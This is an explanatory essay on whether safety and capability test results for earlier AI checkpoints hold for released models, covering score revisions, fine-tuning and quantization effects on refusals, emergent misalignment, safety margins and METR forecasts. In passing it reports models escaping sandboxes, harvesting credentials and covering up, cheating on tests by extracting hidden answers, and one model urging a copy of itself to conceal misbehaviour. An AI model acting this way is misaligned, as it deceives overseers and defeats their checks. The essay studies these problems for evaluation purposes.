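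Meta told The Verge, a technology news site, that it experimented with many versions and that this one was optimised for chat. The company denied artificially boosting the model's scores. Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, later admitted that Meta had "fudged" the results, Fortune reported.

Developers who chose Maverick for its ranking were the most likely to lose out. They could have spent weeks building a product on the public weights before finding that the model was worse at conversation than they expected. They could not have fixed this by paying for a higher setting, as some o3 users could, because Meta had not released the experimental weights.

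### GPT-6 Astra's changing scores

The dispute over GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 was less clear-cut. OpenAI published the launch announcement shortly after 2 p.m. on 3 September, withdrew it, and republished it later that afternoon with different scores. Fortune found the changes by comparing copies saved by an internet archive. Some of the numbers had changed again by the next day.

| Measure | First copy | Later on launch day | Next day |
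|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination rate, Astra | 4.2% | 2% | 4.2% |
| Hallucination rate, GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.2% | 9.4% | 12.2% |
| FrontierMath Tier 4, Astra | 97.6% | 97.6% | 97.6% |
| FrontierMath Tier 4, Claude Fable 5.1 | 87.8% | 78% | 83% |
| FrontierMath Tier 4, GPT-5.6 Sol | 83% | 80.5% | 83% |
| OpenAI's version of ExploitBench, GPT-5.6 Sol | 5.5% | 11.5% | 11.5%, under review |

On launch day, OpenAI cut Astra's reported hallucination rate (how often the model states something false) by about half. It restored the original figure by the next evening. Astra's reported lead over Fable 5.1 in mathematics also grew from about 10 points to 20, although Astra's own score did not change.

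Some of the revisions favoured models other than Astra. OpenAI raised the scores of two Anthropic models on a medical benchmark, and it raised the ExploitBench score of Sol, the older model, from 5.5% to 11.5%. OpenAI said the 11.5% came from a reasoning level that customers could not buy for Sol, and it was considering a return to 5.5%.

An OpenAI spokesperson said that most scores vary by a few percentage points depending on the exact checkpoint, the scaffolding and the test run. The spokesperson said the company had made the corrections to give its best estimate of the performance available to users. That explanation does not fit well with the announcement's note that each score was the maximum at any effort setting.

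The tools a model is given can change its score by far more than a few points. Astra scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, the ARC Prize Foundation's newer benchmark, with a particularly powerful set of tools, and 63% with the benchmark's standard tools. The lower score was still well ahead of any other publicly released model's. Both figures are accurate, but a customer who builds something with ordinary tools is likely to get results closer to the lower one.

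Outside experts disagreed about how suspicious the revisions were. Vincent Sunn Chen of Snorkel AI said he was not surprised, because the checkpoint, the computing allowance and the grading often change in the final days before a launch. He wanted companies to explain what had changed whenever they revised a score. Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, researchers at Stanford, were more critical, noting that companies can rerun tests under different conditions until the scores look good. They also complained that OpenAI's system card gave almost no detail about the hallucination test, not even the number of questions.

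The temporary changes probably did little damage, since they lasted about a day at most. But some reporters and customers will have copied the numbers in that time, and a reader who later finds a 2% hallucination rate quoted cannot tell that OpenAI had withdrawn the figure.

### Variants without tests of their own

Sometimes a developer tests one model and sells a stronger variant alongside it. OpenAI began selling o1 pro mode the day it launched o1, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI Recap*. The mode used more computing power on hard problems and came with a $200-a-month subscription. Mowshowitz found no results in the o1 system card that clearly described o1 pro. He also asked OpenAI about this version and got no answer.

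On 5 March 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.4 Thinking and GPT-5.4 Pro but published a system card only for Thinking. In *The current SOTA model was released without safety evals* (2026), Parv Mahajan and a co-author argued that Pro was probably the best model in the world for several kinds of risky work, including biological research. They found no published safety tests of it.

They had noticed the problem by accident. While evaluating another model, they spent $6,000 running a biology benchmark on GPT-5.2 Pro instead of the cheaper GPT-5.2 Thinking. Pro did noticeably better. On questions about scientific figures it scored 78.3% without tools, comparable to Claude Opus 4.6 with tools. When they looked for OpenAI's own results for comparison, they found that GPT-5.2 Pro had no system card either. OpenAI had released it on 11 December 2025, about two months before Opus 4.6.

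Readers soon pointed out that OpenAI's Pro models had lacked their own cards since at least o3-pro, and that the title was slightly misleading because the Pro models were probably not separate models. They seemed to use the same weights as the Thinking versions, with software that runs several attempts and picks the best. Mahajan and the co-author added a correction accepting both points. They also thought it highly unlikely that GPT-5.4 Pro posed a catastrophic risk, largely because of OpenAI's filters.

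If the weights are the same, OpenAI has a reasonable defence, because a proper capability test should already cover whatever an attacker could build around the model, including software that makes many attempts. An attacker does not need Pro to make many attempts, since anyone can put the same question to the ordinary model repeatedly and ask it to choose the best answer.

The defence works only if the testers allowed that many attempts. Extra attempts can raise scores substantially. In the American and British institutes' tests, the early o1 solved 24% of the Bugged Tools tasks on an average attempt but 64% at least once in ten attempts. On Cybench the figures were 35% and 45%. A product that makes ten attempts will not always select the right one, so its score would fall below the ten-attempt figure. Even part of that gain could move a model from just under a danger threshold to above it.

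OpenAI has accepted this reasoning in at least one case. It ran separate biology tests on the Pro version of GPT-5 because the Thinking version was close to the High threshold and Pro's additional computing might raise the score. Mahajan and the co-author could not tell whether OpenAI had done the same for GPT-5.4 Pro and kept the results private. This leaves them with a narrower complaint, that OpenAI sold a more capable system without publishing test results for it or explaining why it needed no tests.

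### Understated danger and overstated quality

OpenAI tested a weaker version of o1 than the one it released, so the results could have understated the released model's capabilities, and therefore its danger. The Pro variants raise the same concern. The published scores for o3 and Maverick, by contrast, came from versions that performed better than the ones customers received, so they overstated the quality of the products.

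A result that misleads buyers can still be useful for safety. If the o3 that OpenAI showed in December had been too weak to help someone make a biological weapon, the less capable version it released in April would very probably have been too weak as well. This inference works only for capability. Tests of Meta's experimental Maverick would not have shown whether the public version was more likely to deceive its users, because training a model to please voters can make it more or less deceptive.

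Developers also have less reason to correct outdated safety results than outdated benchmark scores. A disappointing benchmark score reduces sales, so a company will want to rerun the test on its newest checkpoint, but nobody there has a commercial reason to rerun a dangerous-capability test when a low score already lets the launch go ahead. OpenAI revised Astra's advertised scores within hours, but it published o1's safety results from an older checkpoint and, by Roon's account, blamed the pace of progress. Advertised scores can therefore end up more current than safety results without anyone intending to deceive.

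Outsiders can correct exaggerated claims about a model's quality fairly quickly because they need only the public version. Epoch had a new score for o3 two days after its release, and LMArena ranked the public version of Maverick within days of the complaints. To check whether a developer has understated a model's dangers, outsiders would usually need a version that does not refuse harmful requests, which developers rarely give them. The model would also already be in use by the time they tested it.

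## How much a small change can alter a model's behaviour

Nobody outside OpenAI could check its claim that the checkpoints it tested were "nearly identical" to the models it released. But researchers can measure how small changes affect models with public weights. In their experiments, a model's knowledge usually changes little, but its refusal rate sometimes changes by tens of percentage points. Many other modifications had no effect that the researchers could distinguish from chance.

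### Successive versions of one model

The nonprofit Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) publishes intermediate versions of its Olmo models as well as the finished ones. The paper *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) gives safety scores for several stages of post-training.

Ai2 released Olmo 3 Think, a model that reasons before it answers, in November 2025. According to Ai2's *Olmo 3* (2025), Ai2 then resumed the model's reinforcement learning for another 21 days on 224 GPUs, repeating data it had already used, and released the result in December as Olmo 3.1 Think. This added about 8% to the original training, measured in GPU-days. METR had about three weeks to test GPT-5, so comparing the two Olmo models resembles comparing a version given to testers with the version a developer would release if it kept training the model until they finished.

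Ai2 trained a second model, Olmo 3.1 Instruct, first on example answers, then on pairs of better and worse answers, and finally with reinforcement learning. The table gives percentages for the 32-billion-weight models, each averaged over three runs.

| Test | Think 3.0 | Think 3.1 | Instruct, after examples | Instruct, after pairs | Instruct, final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses harmful requests disguised by jailbreaks (WildJailbreak) | 25.6 | 71.7 | 83.5 | 51.5 | 60.5 |
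| Answers harmless requests that look suspicious (WildJailbreak) | 99.7 | 92.3 | 86.9 | 99.6 | 98.8 |
| Responds safely to a broad set of harmful requests (HarmBench) | 73.5 | 89.7 | 90.5 | 93.9 | 96.0 |
| Avoids writing toxic sentences (Toxigen) | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Answers weapons-related knowledge questions correctly (WMDP) | 65.2 | 67.3 | 60.6 | 65.3 | 66.5 |

During the extra 21 days, the share of disguised harmful requests that Think refused rose from about a quarter to almost three-quarters. Its score on weapons-related knowledge rose by only 2 points, or about 15 of the 734 questions. By contrast, VentureBeat quotes Ai2 as reporting gains of at least 5 points in competition mathematics and 20 on a test of following instructions.

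A developer who tested only version 3.0 would therefore have underestimated how well 3.1 resisted jailbreaks. They would also have missed its new tendency to refuse harmless requests, which rose from 0.3% of those tested to 7.7%. With Instruct, testing only the first-stage version would have made the final model seem safer than it was, because the final model refused far fewer disguised requests. But the final model did better on HarmBench, so a developer could call either version safer by choosing which test to use.

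Some scores hardly changed. Every version passed the toxicity test, but the test cannot reveal small differences if every version passes. The second stage of Think's post-training is more informative. The model refused 17.6% of disguised requests before that stage and 17.5% after it, while its weapons-related score rose by 5 points, so refusals are not always the first thing to change.

Ai2's methods resemble those of the large laboratories, but these steps are bigger than "near-final" suggests. A company that ships a checkpoint saved two days after the tested one should usually see smaller changes, though even neighbouring checkpoints can differ. *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (2026) reports scores from two reinforcement-learning runs on a quick 19-item test. The scores ranged from 14 to at least 18 and fluctuated between nearby checkpoints. GitHub shipped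 the highest-scoring checkpoint from each run.

While Anthropic was developing Claude Mythos Preview, earlier versions of the model escaped from sandboxes (isolated test environments), harvested login credentials and covered up what they had done. The final model did such things far less, according to *Overview*, a summary of the model's system card. Testing only the early versions would have made the final model seem much more reckless than it was.

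### Telling a real change from noise

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same weights can score differently each time they are tested. Suppose Larkspur measures checkpoint A's refusal rate five times on the same test and gets 91%, 93%, 92%, 90% and 94%. The average is 92% and the standard deviation, a measure of spread, is 1.6 points. If checkpoint B scores 90%, the two may well behave alike, but a score of 80% would be hard to explain by chance.

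Larkspur would have to test several neighbouring checkpoints to see how much scores normally drift as training continues, because repeating the test on A does not show this. In *Signal and Noise*, Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025) measure this drift as the standard deviation of the last few checkpoints' scores divided by their average. In models with a billion weights, scores on ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions, spanned 1.7 points across the final 30 checkpoints. These checkpoints came from pretraining, and refusals could drift more during post-training. The measure takes little extra compute, though, because the developer has already saved the checkpoints. It also closely tracked the variation between models that the team trained from scratch with different random starting points.

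Randomness in training can change how often a model complies with unsafe requests. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025), Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues trained a small Llama model five times on the same harmless data with the same settings. They changed only the random seed, the number that determines the order of the data and other chance details. They gave each copy 440 unsafe requests. In the most extreme case, one copy complied with 73% of them and another with 82%, though part of that gap came from random word choice during the test.

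A researcher who wants to know whether a kind of training makes models less safe should treat a safety gap between two copies trained the same way as noise. But the gap can matter to a developer deciding what to release, because customers will get one particular copy. If repeated tests of both copies confirm the gap, one really is less safe, even though the training method doesn't explain why.

Shipping the highest-scoring checkpoint inflates the reported score, as picking the best of several prototypes would have done for Meta. GitHub's models would therefore probably score slightly lower on 19 new items. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist makes a related objection to running the same safety tests on many snapshots and using the results to guide training. If the developer keeps training until the model passes most of the tests, the released model will pass them because it was selected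 to do so, and passing is then weaker evidence that it is well behaved. A developer can reduce both effects by holding back some tests until it has chosen the checkpoint.

### Harmless training and weaker refusals

The best-known evidence that harmless training can weaken refusals comes from *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023), in which Qi, Zeng and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 Turbo on one pass through Alpaca, a public collection of ordinary instructions and answers. They then gave the model 330 harmful instructions and had GPT-4 grade the replies, 31.8% of which received the worst possible grade. The original model's rate was 1.8%. That test used a different system prompt, so the comparison is not exact, but the gap is very large.

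Newer work also finds that training on harmless data can weaken a model's refusals, though it does not show that this always happens. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) describes a sharp weakening as the typical result, sometimes after only 100 examples. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports that refusals weakened substantially in Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B after training on school mathematics, though less than after training on harmful data.

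Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, found a milder effect in a partly similar experiment. They trained four models of 1 to 8 billion weights on five harmless datasets, including the same school mathematics, and gave them 1,840 unsafe prompts after each of five passes through the data. Harmful replies generally became more common over the first two passes, then less common. After the fifth pass, both 8-billion-weight models, one of them Llama-3.1-8B, gave harmful replies about as often as they had before the training. The Qwen model with 4 billion weights had become safer, and only the smallest model was worse on average. A developer who tested after the second pass and released the model after the fifth would usually have overestimated the danger.

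The way researchers grade the replies explains some of the disagreement. After Vishnubhotla and colleagues trained models on multiple-choice questions, the models began to answer everything with a single letter, including requests for dangerous help. A single letter gives no such help, but the automatic judge often marked it unsafe. The results also depended on the benchmark and on whether the judge checked for harmful content or only for refusal.

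Medical training has mixed effects on safety. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) compared medical models with the general models they were built from and found no significant overall benefit. UltraMedical was consistently safer than its base model, while Meditron3, OpenBioLLM and Aloe were less safe than theirs.

All these experiments probably exaggerate what happens in a laboratory's own late post-training, because their training data contained no refusals. Laboratories can mix some in, which helps. When Qi and colleagues added 250 examples of refusals to Alpaca, the share of replies given the worst grade fell from 31.8% to 21.8%, though adding 1,000 did no better. Ai2 also included safety prompts in its development mixes for the second stage of Instruct training, yet the model's refusals of disguised requests fell by 32 points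 in that stage. A laboratory that mixes in safety data therefore still needs to test again.

### Narrow training and broad misbehaviour

In 2025, Betley and colleagues trained models to write computer code with security flaws and found that the models also began to misbehave in conversations unrelated to code. The team called this emergent misalignment. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the effect was strongest in GPT-4o and a Qwen coding model with 32 billion weights. It did not arise when the team used secure code or presented the flawed code as teaching material, so the misbehaviour did not come simply from more training on code.

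Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) point out in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* that the size of the original effect depended on the questions. Betley and colleagues got misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight questions they had picked because the answers were interesting, but 6% of the time on 48 questions they had fixed in advance.

Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the experiment on GPT-4o and 12 open models, using 5,400 code examples and about 40 training steps. They compared each model with a copy trained on secure code, to separate the effect of the flaws in the code from the effect of training itself. The prompts were unfinished sentences, including one about what the model would do to somebody who had betrayed its trust. DeepSeek-V3.1 wrote that it would "end the friendship" after training on secure code, and that it would "track them down and confront them with a gun" after training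 on insecure code.

GPT-4o again became worse, by 13 points on the main test and 23 on a test of deception. But only two of the 12 open models, both with more than 200 billion weights, became significantly worse with both random seeds tried. Three more did so with only one seed. The other ten were more resistant than those two, but this is little reassurance to a laboratory, because its own models are likely to be large.

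The timing of a change in behaviour matters most when testers evaluate a training checkpoint. DeepSeek-V3.1 showed no significant misalignment at step 8 of 40, when it had already learned at least 93% of the coding task, but its behaviour then deteriorated sharply. Testers given the step-8 checkpoint would have correctly reported that it was well behaved, while a company that shipped the step-40 version would have released a badly misaligned model with almost the same coding skill.

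Other training data can have worse effects. Schreiber and Goldstein trained 12 models on reckless medical advice, and all 12 became misaligned on the main test. Stopping training early never prevented this without losing more than a tenth of the skill the training was meant to teach. Part of the reason is that bad medical advice is close to what the test measures. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that training Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial data raised its rate of misaligned answers from 0% to 40.7%. Its score on MASK, an honesty test, fell from 56.3% to 46.2%.

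Researchers still disagree about how deep the change goes. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, describe it as broad but uneven, affecting some questions much more than others. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that a few good examples seemed to cure it almost at once, but most of this effect depended on the length of the example answers. Once the experimenters made the lengths equal, they could repeatedly make models misaligned and then well behaved again. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) introduces a benchmark that measures refusals, capability and misalignment separately and pairs each harmful dataset with a harmless one, so that researchers do not mistake a confused or merely compliant model for a malicious one.

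Reinforcement learning in the last weeks of training can unintentionally have an effect similar to adding sabotaged code, if the model finds a way to cheat on its tasks and the software rewards it. Schreiber and Goldstein cite work in which learning to cheat led to broad misbehaviour without any harmful content in the data, though the effect was weak or absent in two Qwen models. Early tests may not predict how a model will behave later. In *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026), three Qwen models of different sizes showed no harmful exploitation at the start of training but differed substantially by the end.

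Testing each checkpoint would catch some of this. *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (2026) describes an alarm that monitors a model's internal activity during training. On 468 checkpoints not used to build it, the alarm and a separate 140-prompt safety test agreed on whether a checkpoint was dangerous 96.4% of the time. Repaired models need testing too. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) cites a study in which three remedies reduced misbehaviour, but particular contexts, including entirely harmless prompts, could still trigger some.

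### Storing the weights at lower precision

Quantization has little average effect on capability until the rounding becomes coarse. *Sable* (2026) compares Qwen3-32B at 16 bits per weight with an 8-bit version. Scores went from 81.8% to 81.9% on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, and from 93.9% to 94.3% on school mathematics. But when the two versions predicted the next fragment of ordinary text, their first choices matched only 94.8% of the time, so a long reply from the 8-bit version could easily diverge from the original's.

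Tests of models acting as agents gave similar results. In *Towards a Standard, Enterprise-Relevant Agentic AI Benchmark* (2025), 8-bit versions of two smaller Qwen3 models did slightly better than the originals, and the 8-bit version of a Qwen3 model with 235 billion weights did about the same as its original. Llama 4 Maverick was the only model that did worse in its 8-bit version.

Losses grow as a model is quantized to fewer bits. *Quantitative Analysis of Performance Drop in DeepSeek Model Quantization* (2025) reports that a common 4-bit format lowered DeepSeek-V3's average score by 1.35% and a 2-bit format lowered it by 14.66%. On a mathematics competition, the 4-bit version scored 53.3% and the official 8-bit service scored 57.9%, but this difference may be chance because repeated runs varied by three or four points. The 2-bit version scored 31.25%, a drop too large to be chance. For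 reasoning models, *Quantization Hurts Reasoning?* (2025) found that 4-bit weights caused almost no loss but 3-bit weights were risky.

A compressed model may be less safe than the original even if its benchmark scores are the same. *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) tested six models, none larger than about 7 billion weights, in 51 combinations of model and format. In nine of them, text quality held steady or improved while refusals of harmful requests fell by at least 10 points. The table shows four of these, all with 4-bit weights. AWQ and GPTQ are two widely used compression methods.

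| Model and method | Change in text quality, points | Change in refusals, points |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B, GPTQ | +8.5 | −68.2 |
| Phi-2, GPTQ | +3.2 | −55.5 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, AWQ | −0.8 | −22.7 |
| Mistral-7B, GPTQ | −0.3 | −12.3 |

A second AI judge regraded 11,470 replies and did not overturn any of these findings. But Kadadekar also found that many changes had almost no effect. In GGUF, a format popular for running models on personal computers, the 8-, 6- and 5-bit versions all changed the judged refusal rate by less than 3 points. The common 4-bit version did too, so the rounding method seems to matter as well as the number of bits. Compression can even make a model refuse more often, according to the summary of earlier work in *Silent Alarm* (2026).

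The worst losses were in very small models. Compressing a large model to 8 bits is closer to the cases in which Kadadekar detected no effect. Benchmark scores can't confirm that a compressed model still refuses the same requests, but refusal tests on the compressed copy are quick to run.

### The same weights in different surroundings

Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5 had got worse at responding to users who discussed suicide and self-harm, and that it needed improvement in some areas of child safety. The company largely dealt with both problems by updating the system prompt on claude.ai, its chat site, and left retraining for future models. Businesses that build their own products on the same weights write their own system prompts, so they may not get these improvements.

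Fraser and colleagues compared models' replies at a sampling temperature of zero with replies at 0.7, a common setting. Temperature controls how random a model's word choices are. The Llama models they had trained complied with more unsafe requests on average at 0.7, although the results for individual copies overlapped. The Mistral models showed no clear difference.

Engineers can also alter a model's internal activity while it runs, a technique called steering. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* describes applying two forms of steering to the Llama model that training on financial data had made misaligned. One form raised the model's honesty score from 46.2% to 79.4% and the other raised it to 74.6%, both higher than before that training. But the model still gave misaligned answers more than 20% of the time, so the improvement in its honesty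 score did not carry over fully to this other measure of propensity.

Tools and computing power mainly affect capability, and they can change it much more than a few weeks of training can. This happened when the early o1 was given ten attempts and when GPT-6 Astra was given better tools.

Anthropic reasoned that Fable 5 would be about as well aligned as Mythos 5 because the two share an underlying model. This is sensible if the products differ only in their filters, since a filter blocks outputs without changing what the model generates. The argument would be weaker if they also had different system prompts or tools.

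### Which results go out of date first

The safeguards trained into a model are the part of its behaviour most easily disturbed by a small change to its weights. One likely reason is that a model can still recognise a harmful request after it has stopped refusing it. Kadadekar measured the pattern of internal activity associated with refusal and found it almost unchanged in every compressed model examined, including those that had largely stopped refusing. *When Safety Routing Breaks* similarly argues that harmless training disrupts the link between recognising a harmful request and refusing it. That would also explain why refusals can recover quickly with more training. Filters that run outside the model do not depend on this link, but they have more to block when it fails.

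Propensity is harder to rank. The largest changes came from bad training data and appeared in only some models. Yet they could develop within a few dozen training steps, and ordinary tests of skill did not detect them. Capability is the most stable of the three under small changes to the weights, but the least stable when a developer adds tools or allows more attempts. A matching benchmark score is therefore reasonable evidence that a later checkpoint is about as capable as the tested one in the same setup, but poor evidence that it will refuse the same requests or behave as honestly.

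## When results from an earlier version can be relied on

A later checkpoint is usually about as capable as the tested one, but a developer testing for help with biological weapons needs more assurance than that. Zach Stein-Perlman, who follows AI companies' safety commitments, has described two ways to avoid releasing a dangerous model. A developer can test the model it is about to release, or it can test a similar, older model and require a score so low that the new one is very unlikely to be dangerous. The second approach leaves a safety margin, which he and several companies call a safety buffer.

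Responding to a report that OpenAI had rushed its tests of GPT-4o, Stein-Perlman argued that a developer would not need to test the final model if it had tested a recent version and left a large enough margin. He objected that OpenAI's policy depended on testing the models it released, so it had no margin when it tested an earlier version, as it did with o1. He thought OpenAI would probably fail to notice a model that was dangerous but not obviously so.

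He also asked whether it would be better for evaluators to have plenty of time with a model that was 90% trained or to rush a test of the finished one. One reader replied that it depends on which training is missing. If two versions had the same post-training but one had only 90% of the pretraining, they would be so similar that there would be no need to test both. But an early version is more likely to lack a large part of its post-training, which might matter a great deal. Another reader preferred testing the final model because observing it directly takes less complicated reasoning than arguing from an older version.

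### The margin as an inequality

A developer that relies on an older version is claiming that this inequality holds:

*tested score + measurement error + largest expected gain from later changes < danger threshold*

Suppose Larkspur also runs a hacking test with a danger threshold of 50 points, and checkpoint A scores 30. The standard error is 4 points, which is roughly how far a score typically falls from the model's true ability because of the choice of questions and the randomness in its answers. Larkspur adds 1.96 standard errors, or 7.8 points, since the true figure will be higher than 37.8 only about one time in 40. It adds another 10 points for whatever the model might gain from further training before launch. The total is 30 + 7.8 + 10 = 47.8, which is below 50, so Larkspur can rely on A's result to release a later checkpoint.

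If A had scored 35, the total would be 52.8 and the later checkpoint would fail. Larkspur would be unable to rule out danger using the old result, but the failure would not show that the model was dangerous, since 35 is well below 50 and the extra training might have added nothing.

Larkspur could then test the finished model, which would remove the need for the 10-point allowance. If that model also scored 35, the total would be 42.8. Alternatively, Larkspur could measure A more precisely by using four times as many questions. This would roughly halve the standard error to 2 points and bring the total to 35 + 3.9 + 10 = 48.9, which passes. A developer with little time at the end of a project can therefore gain some margin by testing more thoroughly at the start.

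If refusals or badly formatted commands lowered A's score, Larkspur has less margin than it thinks.

### How Anthropic and Google have used margins

Anthropic (2023) built a margin, measured in effective compute, into its first Responsible Scaling Policy, which set out when the company would pause training or delay a release. Effective compute is roughly the computing power needed to train an equally capable model without any improvements in training methods. The company planned to test for dangerous capabilities each time effective compute had grown fourfold, and also every three months in case better fine-tuning or tools had made a model more capable. Rules like these, which state when a developer must test a changed model again, are re-evaluation triggers.

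Anthropic aimed to make its tests trigger a warning while a model's effective compute was still a factor of six below the level at which it would become dangerous. If that level were 60 units, the tests should trigger a warning at 10. In the worst case, a model tested just below 10 units would pass, and the next test would come just below 40. Training could continue during that test, because effective compute would have to grow by another half to reach 60.

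The policy also accounted for improvements made after testing. It counted a model as having reached the next danger level if the model could do something dangerous either immediately or after further post-training that cost less than 1% of the total cost of its training. Tests that met this standard would cover a few days of late adjustments, but might not cover several weeks of reinforcement learning, such as Ai2 added to Olmo 3 Think.

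Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, adopted a similar approach in May 2024. The first version of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* aimed to test models after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of progress in fine-tuning. Google DeepMind planned to design its "early warning evaluations" so that a model would trigger them before coming within the same distance of a Critical Capability Level, Google's term for a danger threshold. In the example above, the alarm would again be set at 10 units, but the next test might not come until almost 60. This margin covers the interval between tests but leaves almost no time to run them.

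The critique *DeepMind's "Frontier Safety Framework" is weak and unambitious* points out that Google described the intervals as an "aim" rather than a commitment, and promised nothing about testing models after deployment.

These margins were probably much larger than most developers need for the last weeks before a launch. Google estimated that a sixfold increase in effective compute corresponded to a model 2 to 2.5 times as large, but a slightly later checkpoint is the same size as the one evaluated. Both companies mainly wanted to avoid training a dangerous model before noticing the risk, and a margin wide enough for that would usually cover late post-training too.

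Both companies now rely more on judgement. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) allowed the company to deploy a model whose capabilities were far enough from the thresholds. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since 8 July, requires a Risk Report every three to six months covering all its publicly deployed models, instead of a new one for each release. Between reports, Anthropic must publish a further analysis if it releases a model that it considers "significantly more capable" than every model whose risks it has already publicly analysed. The policy gives no number for "significantly", so readers cannot calculate how much improvement an old analysis is meant to cover.

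Two weeks later, Anthropic used an argument of this kind for Claude Opus 5. It said in the system card that Opus 5 showed no new concerning alignment properties and was not more capable overall than Claude Fable 5, which it had already assessed as posing very low alignment risk. The EU's code of practice has a comparable test for "similarly safe" models. When the earlier model is more capable, the developer doesn't need to allow for later gains in capability. But a model that is weaker overall can still be better at a particular dangerous task, so the developer also needs to compare the two models on that task.

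Google has kept its early warning tests but now decides case by case whether to repeat them. Under its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), published in April, a new frontier model gets a full assessment before its first external release, with a possible exception for low-risk releases such as those to a few trusted testers. A later version needs another full assessment if it has meaningful new abilities or performs materially better, and if Google believes the improvement could undermine its reasons for accepting the risk. To decide, staff compare checkpoints after each post-training run, using information such as model size and general benchmark scores, and may also run shortened early warning tests.

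Google makes this comparison with the last checkpoint that had a full assessment, which prevents small changes from adding up unnoticed. If Larkspur released five updates that each gained 3 points on the hacking test, and compared each one only with the previous version, every update would look harmless. Together they would add 15 points, which is 1.5 times its allowance.

### METR's finding about models after GPT-5

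METR has used a margin to cover models that did not yet exist. When it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5 in August 2025, it also found that further incremental development of similar models was unlikely to produce AI that made AI researchers more than ten times as fast. It found the same for AI capable of what it calls rogue replication, meaning AI that could obtain the resources it needed to run independently of people and avoid being shut down.

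METR used "incremental" to mean an improvement no larger than the one from o3 to GPT-5, without any change to the model's architecture or access to tools that would meaningfully affect the risk. METR later noted that this definition was circular, because nobody can tell whether a new model is incremental until its capabilities have been measured. METR now prefers to define the limit by things a developer knows in advance, such as months of work or growth in computing power.

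Three months later, METR used this finding when it evaluated GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI coding model. It still tested the model over two weeks, but it could ask the narrower question of whether the model was the kind of small step the finding covered. METR measured the model's time horizon, the length of task (in human working time) that a model completes half the time. Codex-Max's time horizon was 2 hours 42 minutes, up from 2 hours 17 minutes for GPT-5, which fitted the existing trend. METR concluded that Codex-Max was a low-risk incremental improvement. This conclusion relied partly on assurances from OpenAI that METR had not verified, including one that the measured abilities were in line with the growth in training compute.

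METR then extended the argument to cover another six months. It resampled its data many times to get a range of plausible values for Codex-Max's time horizon and for how fast the time horizons of OpenAI's models were growing, and projected each combination forward. It started the projections 60 days early because OpenAI might have had an equally capable model in private before the release. At the 97.5th percentile, the projected time horizon for April 2026 was 13 hours 25 minutes. METR thought most reasonable ways of doing the calculation would give less than 20 hours.

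METR did not name an exact danger threshold but judged that a 20-hour time horizon was still below it. To make researchers ten times as fast, AI would have to do nearly all the engineering with little supervision, since checking AI-written code in detail probably takes more than a tenth of the time needed to write it. Models with a 20-hour horizon would still fail many day-long tasks. METR had also found that models did worse in messy real situations than on its tests. For example, models that could solve hour-long programming problems made catastrophic mistakes when stocking a vending machine.

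The forecast depended on the trend continuing, and METR said it could not rule out a breakthrough or an unusually large increase in computing power. The estimate of 2 hours 42 minutes for Codex-Max was also uncertain. When METR counted cheating as success and removed seven faulty tasks, the estimate rose to about 5 hours 15 minutes, with an upper limit of 17.4 hours. METR still considered this far from concerning, but the upper limit was already close to the 20 hours, even without further progress.

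Cheating became a much bigger problem with GPT-5.6 Sol, which METR (2026) evaluated in June. METR defines cheating as exploiting a bug in the test or using a forbidden method. On one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often in Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same software. The table gives METR's time-horizon estimates for both models, with 95% confidence intervals where METR published them.

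| Treatment of cheating | GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failure, METR's usual method | 2 hours 42 minutes (75 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes) | 11.3 hours (5 to 40 hours) |
| Counted as success | about 3 hours 50 minutes | more than 270 hours |
| Left out | not reported | 71 hours (13 to 11,400 hours) |

METR's usual method put Sol's time horizon below the 13 hours 25 minutes projected for April. But the other two estimates were far above 20 hours, and METR did not consider any of the three robust. It still concluded that Sol could not fully automate AI research, because other benchmark scores and the long-term trend suggested that Sol was not far ahead of competing models. That conclusion may well be right, but the time horizon could be 11 hours or 270, which is too uncertain to calculate a useful margin from.

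### Why margins suit capability better than propensity

A margin works best for something that changes gradually and mostly in one direction, as capability usually does. Further training seldom makes a model much weaker, and progress has been steady enough for METR to extrapolate it.

Safeguards and propensities are less predictable, as shown by the swings in Olmo's refusal rates and DeepSeek-V3.1's abrupt misalignment. An allowance big enough to cover such changes would take up so much of the scale that hardly any model could pass.

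Even an improvement in a propensity score can be hard to interpret. A later checkpoint that does worse on a hacking test is most likely worse at hacking, but one that lies less often in tests may be more honest, or may have become better at recognising tests or hiding its lies. METR was somewhat reassured that Sol's faults were so visible, because this suggested that OpenAI would also notice worse ones, but said it could become more worried if future models showed far fewer faults. OpenAI reported one incident in which a model tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour.

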